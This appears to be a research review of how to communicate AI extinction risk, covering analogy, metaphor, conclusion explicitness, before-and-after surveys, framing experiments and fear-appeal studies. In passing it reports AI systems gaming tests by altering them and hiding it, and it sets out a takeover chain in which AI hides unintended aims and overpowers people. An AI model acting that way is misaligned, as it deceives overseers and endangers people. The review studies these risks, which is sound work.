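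People can also transfer the wrong idea. In one experiment, Gick and Holyoak let students invent their own plans for capturing the fortress. Many wanted to send small groups down a single road one after another, and 42% of those students then suggested spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with 14% of the others. That wouldn't work because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally.

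A speaker who wants listeners to make the connection themselves might do better with two stories than with one. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983), students who had read one story got little benefit from summarising it, from a diagram, or from a sentence stating the general principle. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) describe comparing two analogous examples as the best-established way to promote transfer, and say it works by making people notice what the examples have in common. A teacher has time for this comparison, but someone with thirty seconds of a stranger's attention probably doesn't. Since stating the principle helped students so little, saying "nobody should be allowed to build a thing they don't know how to switch off" may not be enough to make people think of AI.

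### Leaving the conclusion to the audience

Solving a puzzle is different from changing one's mind, and researchers have separately studied whether persuaders should state their conclusions. O'Keefe, in *Standpoint explicitness and persuasive effect*, lists several reasons they might not want to. A stated conclusion gives people something to object to. It can insult them by spelling out the obvious, or annoy them by seeming pushy. People who work out the conclusion for themselves might also hold it more firmly.

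O'Keefe later combined 17 experiments in which one version of a message stated its conclusion and the other left it out. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports that the explicit versions were more persuasive, with a correlation of about 0.10. If half of all readers agree with the message, that means roughly 55% of those who saw the conclusion agree, compared with 45% of those who didn't. O'Keefe found no sign that the effect depended on education or on people's initial views, although textbooks had suggested that educated or sympathetic audiences could do without the conclusion. With only 17 experiments, he could have missed a modest difference between audiences.

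Results also vary a lot around the average. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed the same experiments and calculated that the result of a similar new one would probably fall between −0.19 and 0.37, so in some cases the message without a conclusion would do better. They found much the same for most of the 30 choices they examined, such as whether to use humour or tell a story. The typical advantage was again about 0.10 and seldom reliable.

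*Variations of standpoint explicitness in advertising* (2010) describes an exception from advertising, a study by Sawyer and Howard in which adverts were more persuasive when they left the conclusion unstated. People know that an advert is meant to sell them something, so the advertiser loses little by not saying so. People who hear a talk about job losses have no such reason to guess that the speaker is thinking of extinction.

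Most of the messages in O'Keefe's review left out much less than a substitute message does. One experiment compared AIDS announcements with and without an explicit recommendation to use condoms. Viewers who didn't see the recommendation were still given all the reasons for it and could probably guess it. A substitute message about AI leaves out most of the reasons as well, so O'Keefe's review of a different set of 18 experiments may be more relevant. In those experiments, messages that spelled out their supporting arguments were more persuasive on average, with a correlation of about 0.14. This effect was also small and varied widely between studies.

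### Is crime a beast or a virus?

A metaphor usually names both things being compared, so the audience has less to work out than with an unfinished analogy. In the best-known experiment on metaphors and policy, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (*Metaphors We Think With*, 2011) asked 485 students how the fictional city of Addison should deal with rising crime. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same statistics in both versions.

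Readers of the beast version were more likely to want the police to catch criminals and the courts to jail them. Readers of the virus version put more emphasis on root causes such as poverty and poor schools, but 56% of the students who read it still favoured more enforcement, according to National Geographic's *Is crime a virus or a beast?* Only 3% of students named the metaphor when asked what had influenced them. In a later study, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the metaphor affected even people who couldn't remember it.

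Two of the follow-up experiments in the 2011 paper found no effect. In one, people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read about Addison without any metaphor. The word made no difference to their proposals, so thinking of a beast or virus wasn't enough when the report didn't compare crime to one. In the other, the metaphor came at the end of the report instead of the beginning, and it didn't affect what people wanted to investigate. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think an early metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read next.

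Other researchers have questioned whether the main effect is real. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four experiments in the Netherlands and the United States. The researchers added a version that called crime simply a "problem", and in some versions they removed other phrases that might have reinforced the metaphor, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". In two experiments they also asked about people's preferences beforehand. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read. The first three experiments were too small to rule out a slight effect of the metaphor, so the researchers made the fourth large enough to detect one, and still found no effect.

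Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied with new data in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They reported that the metaphors still had an influence, but that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first experiments, so researchers needed up-to-date measures of what people thought each policy involved. The dispute has not been clearly settled, as one would expect if the effect is small and depends on details of the wording.

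Reviews of the wider research also point to a small effect. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* found an average correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor instead of literal language and changing people's attitudes. O'Keefe and Hoeken got the same figure from a more recent set of 91 results. The earlier review also found a correlation of 0.42 under the best conditions, when a speaker used a single new metaphor early on to describe something familiar. That figure probably overstates the effect, because it comes from selecting the most favourable conditions. An AI that nobody can control is also unfamiliar to most people, so a metaphor for it doesn't meet the last condition.

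### From lost jobs to lost control

None of these experiments was about AI. Gick and Holyoak studied how people solve puzzles, and the other researchers studied persuasion on subjects such as crime and health. Experiments with messages about AI, including bridging messages, are better evidence for what a campaigner should do.

It's also hard to say whether transfer would be more or less common with AI risk than with the tumour. The students knew they had a problem to solve, whereas someone listening to a talk about unemployment has no reason to look for a second subject. On the other hand, the students had to invent a solution, while many Americans have already heard that AI might destroy humanity and would only need a reminder. Someone can also see the parallel and reject it. The students had little reason to resist a treatment for an imaginary tumour, but people may have many reasons not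 to believe that AI could kill them.

A more practical approach is to find out which beliefs a particular audience lacks. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman describe a method for this, which they developed and call the mental-models approach, in *Risk Communication* (2002). They first draw a diagram of how experts think a hazard leads to harm and what could prevent it. Then they interview lay people, starting with very open questions to avoid suggesting answers, and compare the responses with the diagram. Next, they use a questionnaire to measure how common each belief is. After that, they write a message focused on the gaps and mistakes that affect people's decisions, and test drafts on readers before using it.

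For example, some people in the interviews thought that radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, contaminated a house permanently. Anyone who believes this has little reason to test for radon, because a bad result would seem impossible to fix. Radon actually decays within days, so stopping more of it from building up is enough. Repeating the warning that radon causes cancer would not have corrected these people's mistake.

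The same method can be applied, at least roughly, to someone who accepts that AI will take many people's jobs. To conclude that humanity could lose control of AI, she would also need to believe something like this:

1. AI will go on improving until it is better than people at almost all mental work, including planning, persuading people and designing new AI.
2. Companies will let these systems act for long periods with little supervision.
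3. Some systems will pursue aims that nobody intended, because developers train them and can't simply write in the aims they want.
4. People won't notice or correct this in time, perhaps because the systems hide it.
5. A system that starts out with nothing but computers can get enough money, machinery and human help to overpower everyone else.
6. It will use that power in a way that kills people or permanently takes decisions out of their hands.

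Some experts would draw the chain differently, and others reject parts of it. In this version, hearing about job losses makes only the first two beliefs easier to accept. An AI that can replace an accountant must be fairly capable, and the employer will want it to work without supervision.

People most likely fail to reach the third belief, because losing a job to a machine doesn't suggest that the machine has aims of its own. If anything it suggests the opposite, since a company would hardly replace its staff with software that didn't do as it was told. The listener also already has a complete story, in which the company saves on wages and the workers suffer. That story includes solutions, such as retraining or a tax on the profits, so she has no reason to look for a further danger. The students in the tumour experiments showed a slightly similar tendency. Those who had read about the attack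 on the fortress proposed fewer other solutions than those who had read nothing.

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, more people worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents doing it on their own. This would be expected if many people hadn't accepted the third belief, though the pollsters didn't ask them why. A researcher could find out by giving people a message about jobs, asking them to describe in their own words the worst thing AI might do, and noting which links they mention. A second group could read the same message plus a sentence saying that developers can't choose what an AI ends up wanting. If that sentence made many more people describe a loss of control, it would show that the jobs message lacked something they needed.

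### Soares's razor crabs

Soares supplied this missing belief in a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), he first asked the audience to imagine mad scientists who breed incredibly intelligent razor crabs and plan to put them in charge of Facebook accounts, robots, factories and weapons. He said people might laugh at first, but they should worry once the scientists started making progress, and certainly before the crabs won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He then showed news articles about AI models winning those medals.

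The news articles served the same purpose as Gick and Holyoak's hint, because they made it clear that the talk wasn't about crabs. The crabs illustrate the third belief. A breeder can choose which animals reproduce but doesn't design what goes on in their heads, and Soares argued that developers likewise grow AI rather than build it. His next example was birth control. People evolved a desire for sex because it led to children, but they found a way to have sex without having children.

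He then filled in other links. For the second, he pointed to tools that already let AI models run code and browse the web with little supervision. For the fourth, he described coding assistants that alter a test instead of fixing the program, apologise when someone complains, and sometimes do it again while hiding it better. For the fifth, he said that humans started out naked on the savannah and ended up with nuclear weapons, and that the savannah was a much harder starting point than today's digital world. By the end, he had named the danger and called for a halt to developing superintelligence.

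The crab comparison could still mislead someone who heard only the opening. Mad scientists and animals with blades suggest villains and vicious machines, but Soares's argument doesn't depend on either. A listener might conclude that the laboratory needs better people in charge, much as some students concluded that the rays should be spread over time. Soares reduced this risk by explaining which part of the comparison he meant.

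He also complained that people in Washington still thought the issue was job loss and the economy. If he is right, those people have accepted the familiar harm but not moved on to the unfamiliar risk, as we would expect if the chain is broken. But this was only his impression, and at least some members of Congress have discussed existential concerns among themselves.

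## What happens when people are told directly that AI could cause extinction?

People who heard Soares talk about razor crabs at Harvard could fill in a short survey before and after the event. Soares published the results with his interviewer, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Theirs is one of a handful of studies in which researchers warned people of catastrophe and measured what changed. It is also one of the weakest, because everyone in it heard the warning, which left no control group for comparison. The largest of the studies had a control group and also tested a common complaint about direct framing, that it makes people forget the harm AI already does.

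### An hour at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, describe a 13-minute talk, about 35 minutes of conversation and 13 minutes of audience questions. Kestin had collected objections beforehand and put some to Soares. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they might grasp human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

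The survey asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if nobody outside the AI companies did much to interfere. People chose one of seven ranges. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the answers of 89 of them across both surveys.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. These figures overstate the change, because when answers are given in ranges, the median can only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their answer and 6 lowered it.

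Those who knew less about the subject moved further:

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers in this audience weren't typical, so the results don't establish that direct framing works best on newcomers in general. They had chosen to spend an evening hearing about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and before the talk their estimates were similar to everyone else's in the room, where the average was 50%. In a separate 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to nearly the same question. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only at the end. People who had just learned a lot may have decided in retrospect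 that they had known very little, which would produce some of the pattern in the table by itself.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Some people change their answers when they see a question twice, and some may feel they ought to agree with a speaker they have just applauded, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they were less impressed than those who answered both, the average rise is too high. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an interest in the result. He and Kestin acknowledge the self-selected audience, the missing answers and the possible social pressure.

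The survey can't show how much the talk persuaded anyone, but an hour of plain talk about extinction seems unlikely to put people off, at least if they are already willing to listen. Only 6 of 89 people lowered their estimates, and more should have done so if the talk had put them off.

### News items in 2023

Alexia Georgiadis used the same before-and-after design three years earlier, with people who had not bought a book or gone to a lecture. She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They read an article or watched a video about the danger, such as a CNN item in which Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race, or a 500-word explanation of the threat from the news site Vox. Georgiadis worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public aware of such risks. According to its *Paper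 Summary*, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it 4.8 points more than articles did.

The summary also reports that 40% of participants became more aware of the risk. Georgiadis asked them to list the events most likely to cause human extinction, and counted people as more aware if they ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. She counted everyone else as unaffected, including anyone who ranked AI lower. People's answers vary a little each time, so this method would find some increase in awareness even if the articles had no effect. The average estimate doesn't have this problem because rises and falls cancel out, but like the Harvard figures, it has no control group for comparison.

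The Existential Risk Observatory says in a reply to a reader that more than 90% of people didn't mention AI or robots when they first listed likely causes of extinction. They usually wrote about climate change, asteroids or pandemics. Yet when Georgiadis asked about AI by name in early 2023, the average estimate was already 13.5%. So most people either had an estimate in mind or could come up with one when asked, even though they hadn't listed AI themselves.

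### The "Doomsday" packet

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people think differently about AI when a text describes it in human terms, for instance by saying that it "thinks". They gave 718 Americans neutral passages with or without such language, and it made little or no difference to most of the opinions they measured. To check whether any text could change people's opinions in one sitting, they gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. One passage warned that AI might soon be as powerful as nuclear weapons.

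These readers took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society afterwards, and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinion on AI's effect on society had shifted than if it hadn't, and 37 times more likely for opinion on safety testing. There was almost certainly some change in both, but Bayes factors don't measure how big the changes were.

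The packet didn't clearly change people's views on whether humans might lose control of AI, though with 97 readers, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. This was the belief closest to what most people who warn of extinction worry about. Readers may have absorbed the general alarm more readily than the specific danger, or the excerpts may have included too little about loss of control to teach them anything.

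The result on safety testing is less secure than its Bayes factor suggests. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing and loss of control before and after the reading, and everyone saw them in the same order. If the later questions about testing were more likely to draw doubtful answers, people would have seemed less confident whatever they had read. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so wording can't explain that change. The researchers assigned people to packets at random, but for the Doomsday readers they analysed only the change from before to after and didn't compare it with the change among readers of the neutral passages.

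### What a control group adds

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 research note, describes one of the first experiments to compare a warning about AI with no message. In a survey of a nationally representative sample of Americans, some read a sentence saying that, according to some people, AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Others read a sentence saying that it could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Support for developing AI was 55% among those who read the warning, 58% among those who read neither sentence, and 59% among those who read the hopeful one. Adding pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

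Three points is a small effect, but the warning was short and gave no reasons. In May 2024 other American researchers tested full-length articles on about 3,000 adults. One group read a 405-word mock news article about the risks of AI, a second read one of similar length about its benefits, and a control group read only a definition of AI. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

| Question | After the article on risks | After the article on benefits |
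|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | −0.67 | +0.24 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | −0.67 | +0.24 |
| How important is federal regulation? | +0.21 | No clear change |

The figures are differences from the control group, in points. On every question, the warning changed people's answers more than the good news did. People who read the warning were also more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the problems AI might cause before releasing more of it.

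This experiment isn't a clean test of direct framing, because the article on risks covered the same everyday topics as the one on benefits. It warned, for example, that students might stop learning to write, and it mentioned surveillance and unfeeling robots. It is closer to what this report calls a substitute message. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so it probably kept more careless participants, and the groups may have differed slightly as a result. An effect of 0.8 is too large to dismiss for that reason, but one of 0.21 is less certain.

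### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of direct framing worry that warnings about a speculative future catastrophe draw attention and resources away from biased algorithms, misinformation and invasions of privacy. This concerns them more than whether the warnings persuade people. A *Nature* editorial made this argument in June 2023, and so have the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell. If they are right, warning people about extinction does harm even when the warning is accurate.

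Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed this distraction argument from newspapers, blogs and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the debate on policy, where they ask to regulate themselves.
3. It lets AI companies keep public discussion on future risks.
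4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

If talk of existential risk does all this, the argument goes, then it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first two effects. Investment in generative AI (systems that produce text or images) grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry. They also see no reason why more investment must distract from present harms, because some of the money could go towards reducing them. Many of those who signed the CAIS statement alongside the executives were academics and others with no company to protect. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so he isn't neutral, but the burden of proof is still on whoever claims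 that one thing caused another.

All four effects concern companies, investors and politicians, so an experiment on ordinary people can't test them. Critics often also claim that members of the public who hear about extinction will care less about everything else. This simpler claim is easy to test, and it matters to campaigners on both sides of the framing dispute because, if it is true, organisations working on different harms are competing for the same limited public concern.

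### Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest test so far. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, recruited through Prolific and balanced for gender and political ideology. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice. For all three experiments, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

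Each participant in the first group saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw five about harms AI causes now, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that any difference between the groups would come from the subject rather than from some newspapers being more lurid than others.

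Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was how probable the outcome was within the next ten years. "Impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi added the last two in the second experiment because they realised people might be mixing up likelihood and impact when they answered the capability question.

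The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. With 69 preregistered hypotheses, a few would probably look significant by chance.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
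| Capability for existential harm, 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability for immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Capability for immediate harm, 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The direct message worked, but its effect was modest. The average rise of 0.28 points is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point while the others stayed where they were. The result appeared in the first experiment and again in the third with different people, which makes it more credible. The effect was weaker on the ten-point scale, where it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

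The only sign that reading about existential threats distracts people from immediate harms is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment. Those readers thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they happened, but the result narrowly missed significance after the correction. They also seemed to think those harms were more likely, and neither change appeared in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, perhaps because a story about a very powerful AI makes every kind of damage seem more feasible.

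The third experiment was large enough that its lack of a significant effect is informative. A calculation from the published P-values (which express how easily chance could produce a result) suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales would be hard to reconcile with the data. If reading five extinction headlines distracts people at all, the effect is very small.

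When the University of Zurich announced the results, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. Participants read five headlines on one day, which is very different from seeing two years of front pages. A newspaper that prints more stories about superintelligence may also have less room for stories about biased software. The experiment couldn't test this competition for space because the researchers decided what everyone would read. It also didn't measure how legislators spend their time.

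Even people who had just read about existential threats remained more worried about immediate harms. Across all groups, participants thought AI was less capable of causing an existential catastrophe than immediate harm, and that such a catastrophe was less likely. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, which, taken literally, would make human extinction about as significant as job losses or misinformation. The rating scale may partly explain this, since someone who rates the impact of misinformation at nine out of ten can rate extinction only one point higher.

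The most important result for the dispute over framing is that people who read the existential headlines answered differently from the control group, without anyone first mentioning their jobs or children. If the familiarity claim were true, the two groups would have answered alike. A defender of the claim could reply that the danger was already familiar by 2024, because these people had seen films about killer robots and a year of news about the CAIS statement. That may be true, but it is also a reason for campaigners not to avoid the subject.

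### Does talk of present harms make extinction seem likelier?

Advocates of substitute messages would benefit from evidence that talking about familiar harms makes people think a catastrophe is more likely, but Hoes and Gilardi didn't set out to study this. Their article has been cited as evidence that a campaign can combine present and future risks. It does show that a campaigner can talk about extinction without reducing concern about bias or jobs, but it doesn't show that talking about bias or jobs increases concern about extinction.

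Their experiments nevertheless provide most of what is needed for such a test. One group read only about immediate harms and answered the same questions about existential risk as the control group. The article graphs both groups' ratings from the third experiment but gives no estimate of the difference between them. Hoes and Gilardi have put their data and code in a public archive, so someone else could quickly calculate the difference. If the headlines about immediate harms raised people's estimates of existential risk, that would cast doubt on the naming claim.

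So far there are conflicting hints about whether learning of one kind of AI risk changes how people see the other. In a factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to go together, ratings of existential and immediate risks formed separate clusters. People therefore seem to treat them as different subjects, and information about one needn't affect the other. But in the first experiment, the existential headlines did make immediate harm seem more feasible. If ideas about AI's power can carry over from existential to immediate risks, they might also carry over the other way, although a story about a biased hiring program gives people less reason to think AI is powerful than a story about the end of the world does.

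### Belief, concern, policy and action

These studies used different scales, but their results can be roughly compared as a share of each scale's length. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, the existential headlines moved belief by 6–7% of the five-point scale and about 3% of the ten-point one. Georgiadis's participants moved by 7 points out of 100, and the Harvard audience by 6. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since one group read headlines and another listened for an hour, and two of the studies had no control group. Still, none of these results suggests that a single direct message converts large numbers of people. After reading or watching the news items, Georgiadis's participants still thought, on average, that humanity had about a four in five chance of avoiding extinction from AI this century.

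The studies provide less evidence about concern than their summaries imply. Hoes and Gilardi write that existential headlines increase "concerns", but they asked people what AI could do, how likely that was and how much it would matter, not how much it troubled them. Kestin and Soares also asked about probability, as did Georgiadis. Hou and colleagues came closest to measuring concern when they found that readers of the Doomsday packet became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but that was a judgement about AI as a whole.

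Policy support seems to move in the expected direction, but perhaps not very far. At Harvard, the share who strongly agreed with the CAIS statement rose from 73% to 85%, but hardly anyone there had disagreed with it before, and people can agree that something should be a priority without supporting a particular law. Georgiadis found that people who had become more aware of the risk widely endorsed government regulation, while support for involving the military in AI development did not rise. In the experiment with mock news articles, the warning reduced support for developing AI about three times as much as it increased support for regulating it, perhaps because regulation was already so popular that support had little room to rise. Those articles weren't mainly about extinction, but in another experiment, which compared fearful and hopeful warnings about existential risk, support for regulation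 was also higher than in the control group.

The least encouraging result for direct framing is that extinction came last in a trial comparing how willing people were to act after reading about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the trial, which the Social Change Lab, a research organisation, ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index of willingness to act, job losses scored 58 and extinction scored 14. These scores only rank the harms against one another, so they don't show whether reading about extinction made people more or less willing to act than reading nothing. More than a quarter of all participants later signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines people who had read about different things.

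*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that events outside the laboratory confirm the ranking. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. But marching through London takes most of a day and signing a petition takes a minute, so we would expect the petition to attract more people even if both were about extinction.

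A fairer comparison would offer the same petition to people who had read about extinction and to people who had read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but in their article they report results only for capability, likelihood and impact.

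## Do people turn away from warnings of extinction?

People who read extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments came away thinking AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues would have expected them to dismiss the idea. In their paper of November 2025, they argue that much of the population may be incapable of engaging with a message about extinction, and that people already worried about AI are unusual in being able to. They give three psychological reasons:

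1. People avoid reminders of their own death. A title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches their attention, but then sets off defences that lead them to reject it.
2. People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves faster and faster feels unrealistic.
3. People engage poorly with anything they can't relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

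The first and third reasons are hard to reconcile. The first is that a warning frightens people about their own deaths, which it can hardly do unless they take it personally, and the third is that they don't take it personally. Each might be true of different people, but campaigners would then have to make the message less personal for some of the audience and more personal for the rest.

Trippenbach and colleagues' best example of a story that did engage the public is also about death. They think reports of teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots led people to search for news of AI regulation. If reminders of death drove people away, these reports should have driven them away too, particularly parents.

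### Do reminders of death make people defensive?

The first reason comes from terror management theory, which psychologists proposed in 1986. According to the theory, people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to their self-esteem and their culture's values, and they hold on more tightly when something reminds them of death.

In the standard experiment, some participants write about their own death while others write about something else, such as watching television or having dental pain. After a short delay, all of them rate one essay that praises their country and one that criticises it. In a 1994 study by Greenberg and colleagues, Americans who had thought about death preferred the pro-American writer more strongly. Other psychologists reported similar results, and a 2010 review found a large average effect of 0.82 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who had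 thought about death scored higher than about 79% of those who hadn't.

Many of these studies were very small. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, note that the first test of the theory had 32 participants and that later ones had as few as 17. A study that small can show a clear effect only if the measured effect is very large, so if journals prefer to publish clear effects, the average published effect will be larger than the true one.

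*Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, describes the largest attempt to repeat the 1994 study, with 21 American laboratories and more than 2,200 participants. About half of the laboratories used a procedure that experts on the theory had helped to design, and the rest designed their own. Neither group found the effect. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

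Three defenders of the theory, including one who had co-written the 1994 study, objected that the project's plan had required at least 40 people in each group. When they left out the laboratories that fell short, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then analysed the data under 45 combinations of rules about which people and laboratories to include. Under most of them, the data were evidence against an effect. The timing may also have affected the results. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, when Americans may have reacted unusually to essays about America. At least one of the original researchers said they wouldn't have run the study then.

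Studies done at other times have also failed to replicate the effect. Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, repeated a different experiment from the same tradition with 128 volunteers and found no sign of the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failures, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, and Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, report several others. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, pooled studies of whether a reminder of death makes people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The published effect was 0.34, but different corrections for selective publication reduced it to between −0.36 and 0.15.

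The theory's claim that reminders of death make people think about death has held up. In Rife and colleagues' study, about 3,400 people in 11 countries wrote about either death or dental pain and then did a word puzzle, such as completing "COFF _ _". Those who had written about death produced more words like "coffin", especially if they did the puzzle straight away. The theory's claims about how people then react are doubtful, and Trippenbach and colleagues rely on those claims.

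Psychologists still work on the theory. *Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience*, for instance, reports that people conform more to others immediately after a reminder of a crisis, and that conforming eases their worry about death. Even if that is right, it doesn't mean people will reject a warning about AI. Someone who conforms when frightened may adopt whatever the people around them think about AI, and someone who clings to their existing values may already distrust technology companies.

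### Do frightening messages backfire?

Research on fear appeals is more relevant, because it tests whether people accept the warning. In a fear appeal, a speaker describes something terrible that will happen unless people follow the speaker's advice. In the 1950s some psychologists suspected that a little fear would motivate people but a lot would make them stop listening or disparage the message. Trippenbach and colleagues expect something similar.

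Later theorists thought the reaction depends on whether people believe they can do something about the threat. In the best-known version, Kim Witte's extended parallel process model of 1992, people first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them. If it worries them, they ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who answer yes to both are likely to act. The others may manage their fear by denying the threat or avoiding the subject.

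Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples with a total of about 27,000 people. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder one or with none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If half of the comparison group agreed with the advice, about 61% of those who saw the frightening message would. The size of the effect depended on the message and on what it asked people to do:

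| Type of message | Average effect | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the advice works or that people can follow it | 0.43 | 92 |
| Doesn't say so | 0.21 | 154 |
| Asks for a single action | 0.43 | 82 |
| Asks for repeated action | 0.21 | 166 |
| Stresses how bad the harm is and that it could happen to you | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stresses only how bad it is | 0.23 | 125 |
| Uses the word "death", effect measured the same day | 0.16 | 70 |
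| Doesn't use the word, effect measured the same day | 0.34 | 124 |

Messages that offered no way to avoid the danger were less effective but still worked on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison between moderate and strong fear, the extra fear made almost no difference (−0.05). That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm, but it gives speakers little reason to make a warning as frightening as they can.

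The last two rows are the best evidence for Trippenbach and colleagues' first reason. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from terror management theory about messages that mention death and found statistical support for none of them. They didn't test the simpler comparison in the table, but a rough calculation from their published margins of error suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 times in 100. Naming death may therefore make a message less effective. But the two sets of messages also differed in subject and in many other ways, and those that named death still had a positive effect. In the few studies that waited at least a day to measure the effect, messages that named death did no worse than in same-day measurements.

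A 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella, which Tannenbaum and colleagues include, shows that reassuring people that the advice will help can matter a lot, even when a message mentions death. The frightening version had an effect of 0.81 with that reassurance and no effect (−0.01) without it. About 280 people took part in each comparison.

Other reviews have been less positive about appeals to fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite a 2007 review that found no effect and a 2013 review that found harmful effects on some outcomes. Their own review covers far more studies, but the results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to how well any particular message will work.

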